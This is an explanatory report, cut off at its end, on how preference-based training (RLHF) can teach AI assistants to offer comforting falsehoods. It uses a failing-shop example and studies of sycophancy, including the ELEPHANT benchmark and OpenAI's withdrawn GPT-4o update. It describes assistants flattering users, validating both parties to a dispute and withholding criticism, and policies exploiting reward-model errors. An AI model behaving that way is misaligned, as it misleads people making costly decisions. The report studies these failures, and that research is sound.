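# How AI trained on human preferences learns to supply comforting falsehoods

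## What the problem is and how assistants are trained on preferences

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models, programs that produce text a few characters at a time. Their developers tune them partly on people's judgments of their answers. People sometimes prefer a reassuring falsehood to an unwelcome truth, so an assistant tuned on their judgments can learn to supply the falsehood. Most research concerns a related failure, in which assistants agree with whatever the user has just said, so much of the evidence on false reassurance comes from that work.

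Suppose the owner of a failing shop gives an assistant her figures and asks whether the business will recover. Sales have fallen for a year, her supplier now wants cash up front, and her savings will cover the rent until spring. The accurate answer is that the business probably won't recover, and that she should talk to her landlord before the money runs out. The reassuring answer is that every shop has slow years, her customers are loyal, and trade will pick up. The reassuring answer is much nicer to read even if it is false, but she has to decide this month whether to borrow against her house.

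The reassuring answer can become the usual one in four steps:

1. The owner wants to hear that the shop will recover.
2. She, or somebody who rates answers to questions like hers, marks the reassuring answer as the better one. The want is now in the data.
3. Training on those data raises the share of reassuring answers the assistant gives.
4. Owners who read those answers believe more firmly that their shops will recover, and they judge the next answer in the light of that belief.

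Nobody has to intend this. The developer may want an honest assistant, and the owner may think she is simply rewarding a helpful reply.

### Comforting beliefs, self-deception and sycophancy

A comforting belief is one that a person wants to be true and feels better for holding. It may well be true, as when the owner of a struggling shop believes it will recover and it does.

Self-deception means coming to hold, or keeping, a false belief because one wants it to be true. Philosophers dispute almost everything else about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Deception* (2006, revised 2023) gives a minimal description in which some motive or emotion leads a person to acquire and maintain a false belief despite evidence to the contrary, and her behaviour may suggest that she is partly aware of the truth. Philosophers mainly disagree about whether self-deception is intentional.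 A liar knows the truth and means to mislead, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that to herself and still believe the lie.

A common solution is to drop the requirement that self-deception be intentional. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, another encyclopedia entry, gives four conditions from the philosopher Alfred Mele that together are enough for self-deception. The belief is false; the person's motives bias how she treats the relevant data; that biased treatment causes the belief; and the data she has better support the opposite conclusion. Van Leeuwen's example is a businesswoman much like the shop owner. She has seen her balance sheets and heard her customers complain, but she takes out a loan anyway because she believes that profits will come soon.

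An assistant complicates the picture, because Mele's conditions describe one person handling her own evidence. An owner who had never seen her accounts and took the assistant's word would be misinformed, which is a different thing. Van Leeuwen discusses a politician whose campaign manager hands him a credible but false report. The politician is not to blame for repeating it, unless he half knows that the manager slants his documents and doesn't bother to check. The owner who has the balance sheet in front of her, suspects that assistants flatter and asks anyway is closer to the politician who doesn't check. What she gets from the assistant is one more piece of apparent evidence on the side she already favours. (There is an awkward case in between. If she has good grounds to trust the assistant, its answer might tip the balance of her data, and then Mele's fourth condition fails and she is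 just wrong.)

This report uses "sycophancy" in the narrow sense defined in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied stance even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for assistants built around long-term well-being, uses the word more broadly for any unjustified agreement or endorsement, including answers that merely protect the user's self-image. In the narrow sense, false reassurance need not be sycophantic, because reassuring an owner who writes that she is finished requires contradicting her.

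Warmth is separate from both. Anderson and colleagues distinguish emotional support from endorsing the user's beliefs. In the shop's case, an assistant can acknowledge that the year has been miserable and still give the bleak forecast.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name. It then went on through other governors and senators to a passage about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

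The further training begins with instruction tuning, in which developers teach the model to reply to people by showing it many examples of questions with good answers. Researchers call the assistant in training a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The policy might give the shop owner the reassuring answer some of the time and the accurate one the rest of the time, and later training changes how often it gives each.

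Developers then collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to one prompt and a person marks the better one. This suits qualities that people can easily recognise but can't write down as a rule. However, the record of a simple comparison includes only the prompt, the two answers and which one the rater preferred, not the rater's reason.

From these records the developers train a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and answers $a$ and $b$,

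$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible.

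Only differences in reward enter the formula. Adding ten to the reward of every answer changes nothing, so a high reward doesn't mean that an answer is good in any absolute sense. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the reward represents whatever aspects of the answer the rater was going by. If raters choose the reassuring answer to the shop owner because it is kind, its reward rises just as it would if they had chosen it for being correct.

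The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model is an imperfect substitute for the raters, and Lambert explains that a policy trained too hard against such a proxy ends up exploiting the proxy's errors.

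Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the starting model's, so an answer that the starting model would almost never have written becomes common only if it receives much more reward. The penalty limits how far training can move the assistant, but it doesn't affect whether the assistant moves towards truth or comfort.

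Today's assistants also learn from other signals. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes rewards for results a program can check, such as correct answers to mathematical problems. Developers also have models judge answers against written principles. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals at the time took into account whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (its written account of how its models should behave), and whether users liked them.

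These other signals should help, but they work better for some questions than others. A program that can check a sum can't check today whether the shop will recover in the spring. Written principles can favour the honest answer, and OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, but their effect depends greatly on how much weight they get against everything else. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and began to withdraw the update within days. The company came to believe that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

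### Who gives the feedback

Paid raters work from written guidelines and mostly judge answers to questions in which they have no stake. A rater who reads the shop owner's question, for example, doesn't risk losing the shop. That ought to make it easier to put accuracy before comfort, but Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may still favour the answer that feels more supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even without sharing the user's belief.

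Users have a stake in the replies they rate. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta on the heart reactions that people leave on messages from the company's chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The hearts are concentrated in conversations involving emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave them to end a conversation on a pleasant note. The sample is therefore small and far from random, and users have no guidelines telling them to check the facts first.

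Engagement is what users do, such as whether they come back the next day, how long they stay and which assistant they pick, rather than how they judge a particular answer. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to remain active in their second week. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds. This is a correlation, but it was one of their reasons for choosing hearts as the training signal. They also warn that retention itself is much harder to model, because it may have little to do with any single response. OpenAI examined usage patterns when it tested a new version on a small group of users before release. In these accounts, engagement influences which signal developers train on or which finished version they ship, but it is not itself the training reward.

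All of this feedback normally arrives before the outcome is known. The owner can press thumbs-up within a minute, but the rent money won't run out until spring. Anderson and colleagues make the general point that the outcomes people care about come late and are hard to observe, so training relies on signals that are plentiful and immediate.

### How well the evidence supports each step

People want reassurance, and psychologists have studied this motive directly. Yet when asked what they want from AI, people most often say truth, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). Both findings can be true, because someone can want assistants to be truthful in general and still want good news about her own shop.

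There is good evidence that human feedback records what people want to hear, at least when they want agreement. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reports that in existing preference data, people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's views, and that they sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model, which differed only in their standing instructions. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Participants nonetheless rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. The study detected no gain in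 approval for the versions told to flatter over the ordinary one.

People also tend to prefer sycophancy when they choose between assistants. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. They tended to explain that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who picked another assistant to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

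Training's effect on how often assistants agree with users is also well documented, but it varies by prompt. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers that endorsed a user's factual mistake and answers that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On most prompts the correcting answers scored higher, and selecting for high reward there made sycophancy rarer.

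There is less evidence about comfort itself. The closest result is in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which found that RLHF made a model's claims more positive and increased the number of overly optimistic ones. Deceptive claims increased more when the model had no information about the truth than when it had bad news to report. The prospects of a struggling shop are often similarly uncertain. Han and colleagues found that training on hearts made an assistant more cheerful. That doesn't mean its answers were false, but their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it offered little protection against falsehoods.

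Naveed and Fain cite two earlier experiments in which sycophantic assistants made people surer of themselves, one by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts and one by Rathje and colleagues on politics. Naveed and Fain's own study found no significant difference between versions of the assistant in how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to the accurate version were more likely than users of the ordinary one to end up less confident. These studies looked at opinions and personal conflicts, so applying their findings to an owner's hopes for her shop is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

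The last link, from strengthened belief to later feedback, is more speculative. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who share a user's misconception will favour the answer that repeats it, and that the bias should therefore be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. If they are right, an owner who came to believe a false reassurance will later rate an accurate answer lower.

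## Why people want reassuring beliefs and what limits the want

A shop owner wants to hear that her shop will recover, partly because a recovery would be good for her and partly because expecting good news makes the months of waiting easier. Economists use the term belief-based utility for the way a belief can make its holder better or worse off directly, apart from any decision she bases on it.

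*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016), a survey of research on beliefs that people value for their own sake, describes familiar cases in which people refuse free information because they fear what they will learn. It contrasts these cases with the standard economic view that more information never hurts, because a person can always ignore a fact she has no use for. If the owner dreads the forecast itself, she may be willing to give up some accuracy to keep a comforting belief, and that willingness is her demand for comforting beliefs.

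### Trading comfort against bad decisions

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) asked which beliefs would make a person's life go best on average, counting both how she feels beforehand and how things turn out. The person in their model chooses sensibly given her beliefs, but her probabilities don't have to match the true ones. Because she has to act on her beliefs, she can't enjoy the prospect of being rich next year while saving like someone who expects to be poor.

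For the shop, let $p$ be the true chance of recovery, $q$ the chance the owner believes in, and $a(q)$ the amount she borrows if she believes $q$. With one period of waiting and one in which the result arrives, her well-being is

$$W(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E_q\big[u(a(q))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,E_p\big[u(a(q))\big],$$

where $u$ measures how well things turn out for her. The first term averages over the outcomes using her own odds, because those determine how she feels while waiting. The second uses the true odds, because those determine what actually happens. The loan appears in both terms.

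If her belief is accurate to begin with and $q$ rises slightly, she feels better at once. She also borrows a little too much, but this does her almost no harm at first, because a loan slightly bigger than the best one is nearly as good. A little optimism therefore typically leaves her better off. Brunnermeier and Parker describe this as a first-order gain and a second-order cost.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the true chance of recovery is 20%, each percentage point of overestimate adds 2 units of comfort over the winter, and the harm from borrowing too much is 0.05 times the square of the overestimate.

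| Her belief | Overestimate (points) | Comfort gained | Cost of over-borrowing | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21% | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| 30% | 10 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 40% | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 40 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The best belief here is a 40% chance of recovery, twice the true chance. If she has to borrow against her house, and mistakes become four times as costly, the best belief falls to 25%. If she has no decision left to make, a mistaken belief costs her nothing, and nothing in the calculation stops her from becoming certain of recovery.

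Brunnermeier and Parker know that this last result is extreme. They allow that people may be unable to push their beliefs far from reality for other reasons, but leave those reasons out to keep the model simple. Their main restriction is that nobody can believe in something impossible, such as winning a lottery without a ticket.

They don't suppose that anyone makes this calculation consciously. One interpretation they offer is that people start out optimistic and then think harder when a mistake would have serious consequences. This fits the experiments they cite, in which people gave optimistic probabilities particularly when nothing depended on them. The model also implies that people will favor long shots. An investor may buy an asset that loses money on average if it has a small chance of a huge return, because she can enjoy imagining that return in the meantime. A last loan to save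 a shop has some of the same appeal, although losing a house is much worse than losing the price of a lottery ticket.

### How people protect the belief they want

Wanting a belief doesn't make it easy to hold, especially for someone with contrary evidence, such as a year of bad sales figures. Bénabou and Tirole focus mostly on how people manage to hold such beliefs anyway. In their basic model, a person receives news at the first date, lives with her beliefs and acts on them at the second, and the outcome arrives at the third. The distortion happens after she receives the news and before she uses it.

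They group the methods into three types. Strategic ignorance is avoiding the news, such as when the owner leaves the bank's letter unopened. In reality denial, she reads the letter but doesn't change her mind as much as she should, perhaps because she blames the whole year on bad weather. In self-signalling, she orders stock for the spring and later treats the order as evidence that she must have had good reason to expect customers.

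People also often misremember in their own favor. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Chew, Huang and Xiaojian in which people answered four questions from an IQ test. Two months later the experimenters showed them the same four questions and two new ones, with the answers, and paid them to recall accurately how they had done. People were six times as likely to remember getting a question right when they had got it wrong as to make the opposite mistake. For the new questions, 56% of people claimed to remember answering correctly, and only 9% incorrectly. Some of this may be hindsight, since the answers were shown and a question looks easier once you know the answer.

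Bénabou and Tirole also think comfort is only one reason to want a hopeful belief. Confidence keeps people working at long projects they would otherwise abandon, and people who believe in themselves find it easier to convince others. An owner who expects to recover opens on time every morning and may talk her supplier into another month of credit. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, however, feeling better is the only reason to distort a belief, and any change the distortion makes to her actions is a loss.

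The two accounts also emphasize different stakes. Bénabou and Tirole argue that the more someone has already invested in something she can't easily sell, the stronger her incentive to deny bad news about it. They cite an experiment in which Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident and assigned one person to each side. When people learned their side before reading the file, the two sides made very different predictions of what the judge would award, even though they earned money for accuracy. The difference was much smaller when they learned their side only after reading. So what the owner has already put into the shop should make her want the hopeful belief more, while the loan she hasn't yet signed gives her a reason to get the forecast right. If she persuades herself, she will want to put in more money, which increases her stake again.

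### People who don't take a genetic test

The stakes in laboratory studies are small, but they are much higher for people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age and has no cure. Someone with one affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene responsible, and a blood test can show for certain whether she does.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used records on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test when they enrolled. About 7% took it over ten years, although the laboratory charge was only $200–300. Roughly every nine months, an examiner looked for early signs of the disease without telling participants the result, and participants estimated their own chance of carrying the gene.

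These estimates barely followed the signs, with the average rising from about 40% to just over 50% as the true chance rose towards 100%. Among untested people with unmistakable signs, 11% said there was no chance that they carried the gene. People also acted on these beliefs. Those who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't, but people who were unsure mostly retired at the same rate as those who knew they didn't carry it.

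Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Let $p$ be the chance of carrying the gene, and let $\Omega$ be the loss from planning for a healthy life and then falling ill. Good health is worth 1, and $\delta$ is the weight a person puts on looking forward to it. For someone who would otherwise assume she is healthy, the test, before counting its price, is worth

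$$p(\Omega - \delta).$$

The news is bad with probability $p$. In that case she gains $\Omega$ from the test, because she can plan properly, but loses $\delta$, the pleasure of expecting to be well. If $\delta$ is larger than $\Omega$, she will refuse even a free test. If it is smaller, the test becomes more valuable as her risk rises, at least while she would otherwise go on living as though healthy. This fits another finding from the study, that people with more signs of the disease were more likely to get tested.

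Oster and colleagues acknowledge that low testing rates alone wouldn't prove much, since people put off many things that would benefit them. The beliefs are harder to explain in other ways. The disease can impair thinking, which could distort beliefs, but people with mild signs showed the same pattern, and the researchers adjusted the true risks for the chance that people hadn't noticed their own symptoms. However, the sample excludes anyone who took the test young, and those may well be the people who most wanted to know.

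A business owner who asks an AI assistant about her prospects instead of paying an accountant may be doing something similar, though an accountant's forecast is less certain than this test.

### Whether people discount bad news

Unlike someone who refuses a test, the owner has already seen her figures. The question is whether people give too little weight to bad news they have received.

The standard for comparison is Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should move a probability. Suppose ten people take an IQ test and one of them has no idea where she ranks, so she gives herself a 50% chance of being in the top five. She then learns that she ranked below another member of the group, picked at random. Her estimate should fall to 22%. If she had ranked above that person, it should have risen to 78%. The evidence is equally strong in both directions, so it should move her estimate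 by 28 points either way. Someone who moves up 28 points after good news but down only 15 after bad news is treating the two differently.

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, tested how people update their beliefs about their own intelligence and beauty. Participants estimated how likely they were to hold each rank, learned whether they ranked above or below another randomly chosen participant, and then estimated again. They followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news they gave too little weight to its strength and their responses were much less predictable. In a neutral version with nothing personal at stake, the direction of the news made no difference. Participants who had come to expect a good rank were willing to pay to learn their true rank, while those who expected a bad one were willing to pay to avoid learning it.

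Later results are much more mixed. In *Belief updating*, Barron told people the starting odds of two possible states and paid them more if one of the two was true. On average, they updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes and showed no asymmetry between good and bad news, although individuals varied a lot. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) tested over 1,500 people on topics such as cancer survival and infant mortality, where news can be pleasant or unpleasant without reflecting on the person who hears it or being useful to them. It found no tendency to trust good news more, and the estimate was precise enough that a small sample is unlikely to explain the result.

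Many studies also use a problematic method in which people estimate the chance that some event will happen to them, learn how common it really is, and then estimate again. *Optimism where there is none* reports three such experiments, with 300 people in total, about events that were neither good nor bad. The apparent asymmetry in how people updated their estimates showed up anyway. Nobody has a motive to be optimistic about a neutral event, so at least part of the effect in earlier studies probably came from the design.

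Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, acknowledges that studies conflict even on the direction of the bias. In her experiment, she added a control condition meant to isolate the effect of how the news feels, and found a strong asymmetry.

Some people sometimes give too little weight to bad news that reflects on themselves, but the evidence doesn't show that people generally believe good news and ignore bad. The null results mostly concern money or the wider world. One exception is an experiment by Mayraz, cited by Bénabou and Tirole, in which people assigned to be "farmers" or "bakers" forecast the price at which they would later trade, and each group predicted the price that suited it. The owner's forecast concerns money, but it also reflects on years of her own work, which makes her more like Eil and Rao's participants than Barron's. Besides giving bad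 news too little weight, she can reach a comforting belief by avoiding the news or looking for a more favorable explanation of it.

### The need for a plausible case

Motivated reasoning means handling evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people who want to be accurate use the ways of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion lean towards those most likely to produce it. But they can reach that conclusion only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable.

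A shop owner can blame the weather for a bad year if every other shop on the street had one too. If the shop opposite has just hired two more people, she needs another explanation and may not find one.

This is the kind of restriction that Brunnermeier and Parker left out, and it is easy to add in rough form. Let $q^*$ be the belief at which comfort and cost balance best, and $\bar q$ the most hopeful belief for which she can make a plausible case. Then she ends up believing

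$$q = \min(q^*, \bar q).$$

In the table, $q^*$ was 40%. If the best argument she can think of supports only 30%, she stays at 30%, though a better argument would move her higher.

Other people can supply the argument. Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, starts from the same limit, that people can only bring themselves to believe what they can rationalise. He argues that when many people want to believe similar things, a market develops in which suppliers compete to produce the rationalisations in exchange for money and social rewards. His example is political media, where a commentator who explains why the other party is to blame for everything gives viewers an argument they can use, and they reward him with money or attention. Bénabou and Tirole describe the demand side of politics similarly. In their account, if voters want to hear that problems have painless solutions,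 politicians who want office and media companies that want profit will tell them so.

Williams's market depends on many people wanting similar beliefs, presumably because an argument takes work to produce and has to find an audience. No newspaper will print an argument that one failing shop will survive, but an assistant can write one in seconds, at almost no cost, using the owner's own figures. An assistant inclined to reassure can therefore supply rationalisations for hopes that only one person holds. This suggests that people who use such assistants will believe more of what they want to believe.

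### Whether cheap justifications weaken the limit

One reason for doubt is that justifications may have been easy to find all along. Bénabou and Tirole say that even a very weak excuse is often enough, and point to experiments in which people used flimsy excuses for dishonesty or for ignoring harm they did to others. If $\bar q$ is already above $q^*$, as it may be, another argument has no effect. The 11% of people with unmistakable signs of Huntington's who gave themselves no chance of carrying the gene evidently reached that belief without an assistant's help. Still, excuses for one's own behaviour are unusually easy to find, because nobody else can check a motive. A balance sheet is harder to explain away, so the limit probably matters more for the owner than for the people in those experiments.

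Research on reasoning ability gives the inference some support. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Kahan and colleagues, which found that people who scored highest on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking were less prone than others to self-serving mistakes on neutral questions, but more prone to them on politically charged ones. If skill at making a case helps people believe what they like, borrowing an assistant's skill might do the same. But this work compares different people on political topics, and they may differ in other ways, such as how much they care about politics.

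The optimal-expectations model raises a more awkward objection. If the owner's preferred belief is the one that balances comfort against the losses from worse decisions, then an assistant that moves her from 30% to 40% helps her, and her net gain in the table rises from 15 to 20. But the table leaves out her landlord and her supplier, who lose money if she holds on too long. She may also take the assistant's answer as evidence, which can carry her past 40% to a point where the losses offset the comfort. And the gain assumes that she doesn't notice her belief is being shifted. Bénabou and Tirole consider people who know that they shade bad news and therefore trust good news less. In their benchmark case, the lost confidence exactly cancels the comfort, leaving only the harm from the bad decisions.

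That kind of self-awareness might also protect her. If she knows that assistants tend to reassure everyone, she should give the reassurance little weight, since an argument that anyone can get by asking is weak evidence. But she would have to discount it completely to restore the limit. Bénabou and Tirole note that a person's belief stays too high as long as she can't fully reconstruct the bad news she has censored. The owner can recognize that the assistant's answer is probably too reassuring and still not know what a franker answer would have been.

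Not every rationalisation is self-deception, either. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2019) discusses people who act first and then invent the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. He suggests this may be useful because it moves information between parts of the mind that represent it differently. Perhaps the owner keeps the shop open because she has picked up something from her customers that she has never put into words, and the reasons she comes up with afterwards capture some of it. That would be an argument for letting her find her own reasons, since an assistant that has never seen the shop has no such experience to draw on.

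Finally, an assistant can write the case against recovery as easily as the case for it. This helps an owner who mainly wants to be accurate, because she can ask for both and compare them, and the bleak one may include things she wouldn't have thought of. An owner who mainly wants comfort can ask only for the hopeful one. If an owner doesn't say which she wants, the answer depends on how developers trained the assistant.

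## How reassurance differs from agreement

An assistant's answer to the shop owner can agree with her, tell her what she hopes to hear, or be warm in tone, and often it does all three. If she writes that trade will surely pick up in the spring, a friendly "yes, it will" both agrees with her and reassures her. But if she writes that she is finished, a forecast of recovery tells her what she hopes to hear while contradicting her, whether its tone is warm or curt.

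Suppose one assistant always endorses whatever the owner says, and another always forecasts recovery because that is what she wants to hear.

| What she writes | State of the shop | Agreeing assistant | Reassuring assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We'll be fine" | Sound | Forecasts recovery: right | Forecasts recovery: right |
| "We'll be fine" | Failing | Forecasts recovery: wrong | Forecasts recovery: wrong |
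| "We're finished" | Sound | Forecasts failure: wrong | Forecasts recovery: right |
| "We're finished" | Failing | Forecasts failure: right | Forecasts recovery: wrong |

When a business owner is hopeful about her business, an assistant that agrees with her and one that reassures her give indistinguishable answers. When she is afraid it will fail, they give opposite answers. If her fear is correct, the agreeing assistant is right, and the reassuring one may persuade her to borrow against her house. If her fear is mistaken, the agreeing assistant may help her close a sound business.

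Penalizing sycophancy in the narrow sense used by Shapira and colleagues does not discourage an assistant from talking an owner out of a correct fear. Training the assistant to contradict people more often is a cruder remedy, and it would make that error more common.

The table applies only if the owner wants to keep her shop. If she is exhausted and hoping to be told it is all right to close, the bleak forecast would comfort her instead.

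### Social sycophancy

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, describe something close to the owner's correct fear. A user writes "I think I did something wrong", and the assistant replies that she didn't and that her actions make sense. The assistant has rejected the belief she stated, but it has told her what she implicitly wanted to hear. They call this social sycophancy, meaning that the assistant affirms the user herself, including her actions, her perspective and her self-image. They note that it can conflict with older notions of sycophancy, which concern agreement with explicit claims. (If she really did nothing wrong, of course, the reply is simply correct.)

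The idea of social sycophancy draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. False reassurance partly overlaps with social sycophancy.

A shop owner can want her shop to recover without feeling that its failure would reflect on her. An assistant can also give her a bleak forecast while protecting her self-image, by telling her that she ran the shop well but customers stopped coming to the street.

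### What ELEPHANT measures

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, turned the concept into a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and ran it on 11 models. It covers four behaviours:

- validation, or affirming the user's feelings and perspective
- indirectness, or hedging where clear guidance would help
- accepting the user's framing without questioning its assumptions
- siding with whichever party to a conflict is asking

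For validation, indirectness and framing, another model labels each answer as showing the behaviour or not. The score is the average difference between the model's label and the label for a human answer to the same question,

$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big(s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\big),$$

where $P$ is the set of questions and $s$ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A score of zero means that the model does it as often as people do. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the models did all three much more often:

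| Behaviour | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validates the user | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

The gap was about as large on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, even though the researchers chose posts by people the forum had judged to be at fault. Strangers online may be blunter than most friends, so the size of these gaps depends partly on whom the researchers chose for comparison.

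The test of siding with both parties avoids that problem. The researchers took 1,591 disputes in which the forum had sided with the poster and used a model to rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother after an insult, and the mother asks whether the insult was wrong. GPT-4o told both of them that they weren't wrong, while Gemini sided with the daughter. Across all the models, both parties were told they weren't wrong in 48% of pairs, ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Wang's short student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers.

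Emotional validation often isn't false reassurance. One woman in the advice set asks how to be more confident when making friends, and the assistant tells her that her feelings are completely normal, which is kind and probably true. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an earlier version of the benchmark, defined emotional validation partly as language that reassures the user. But this is reassurance about having a feeling, and it needn't include any false claim about the world.

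The framing score counts accepting a comforting belief the same as accepting a painful one. For this part of the test, the researchers collected 3,777 statements that rest on unsupported assumptions, and models accepted the assumption 86% of the time. One person holds the pleasant belief that an ex was her soulmate, while another holds the painful belief that her partner doesn't care about her.

Siding with both parties to a dispute comes closest to reassurance, because someone who asks whether she was wrong presumably hopes to hear that she wasn't. But each party also tells the story from her own side, so an assistant that agreed with the slant of every account would get the same score as one that told everybody what they hoped to hear.

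### A test that could separate them

The usual test for sycophancy adds a false opinion to a question, such as "I think Nice is the capital of France", and checks whether the model's answer moves towards it. Cheng and colleagues object that people rarely state their beliefs so explicitly when they ask for advice. An example like this also can't distinguish reassurance from agreement. People have little reason to want Nice to be the capital except to have been right, so the answer they hope for is the same as the one they stated.

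A sycophancy test that checks whether an assistant's answer changes when the user states an opinion can miss reassurance, even when the user cares about the answer. Suppose a tester, writing as the owner of a failing shop, shares its accounts and asks for a forecast twice, once adding "I think we'll be fine." The owner wants the shop to survive in both cases, so an assistant that always reassures will forecast recovery both times. The added opinion makes no difference, and the assistant appears to be free of sycophancy. If the tester adds "I think we're finished" instead, the same assistant contradicts the owner and appears independent.

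A better test would vary what the owner wants separately from what she expects. The tester could use the accounts of real shops whose fate is already known, and write four versions of each question. In two of them the owner longs to keep the shop, and in the other two she would be glad of a reason to close it. Within each pair, she expects recovery in one version and failure in the other. The results for shops that went on to fail might look like this, with invented numbers for the share of answers that forecast recovery:

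| | Expects recovery | Expects failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants to keep the shop | 70% | 50% |
| Wants a reason to close | 40% | 20% |

The forecast moves by 20 percentage points when her expectation changes, which is the effect of agreement, and by 30 when her wish changes, which is the effect of telling her what she hopes to hear. The ordinary test of inserting an opinion compares only numbers in the same row, so it would measure the first effect but not the second. The versions in which she wants to close are needed because some models may forecast recovery too often for every business. Such a model would do so in all four boxes, whatever she wanted.

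No published study seems to have run this whole test. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers first asked seven models to comment on the actions of a post's narrator, as though the narrator were a stranger, and then sent each model the same post as the user's own message. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone who was a jerk to people at college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. One model called this highly unethical when the juror was a stranger, but only gently mentioned that jurors should be impartial when the juror was the user.

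Overall, models left out between 28% and 46% of their critical judgments when they addressed the person concerned. They rarely became harsher. Telling the model that the user had been lonely or distressed generally made it leave out more, often by avoiding a verdict altogether. Part of the gap found without that information may have arisen because the researchers explicitly asked for an evaluation only in the stranger's version.

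This design keeps the facts constant and changes who is asking, as the matched test would need to. But it varies the user's general mood rather than what she wants to be true. The researchers also left out fear, the emotion that matters most for the shop owner, on the grounds that people usually feel it about a particular event rather than as a lasting state.

### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used five models to test whether developers can make an assistant's tone warmer without affecting its accuracy. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them more warmly while preserving the meaning and the facts. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and asked it questions with checkable answers about trivia, common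 misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

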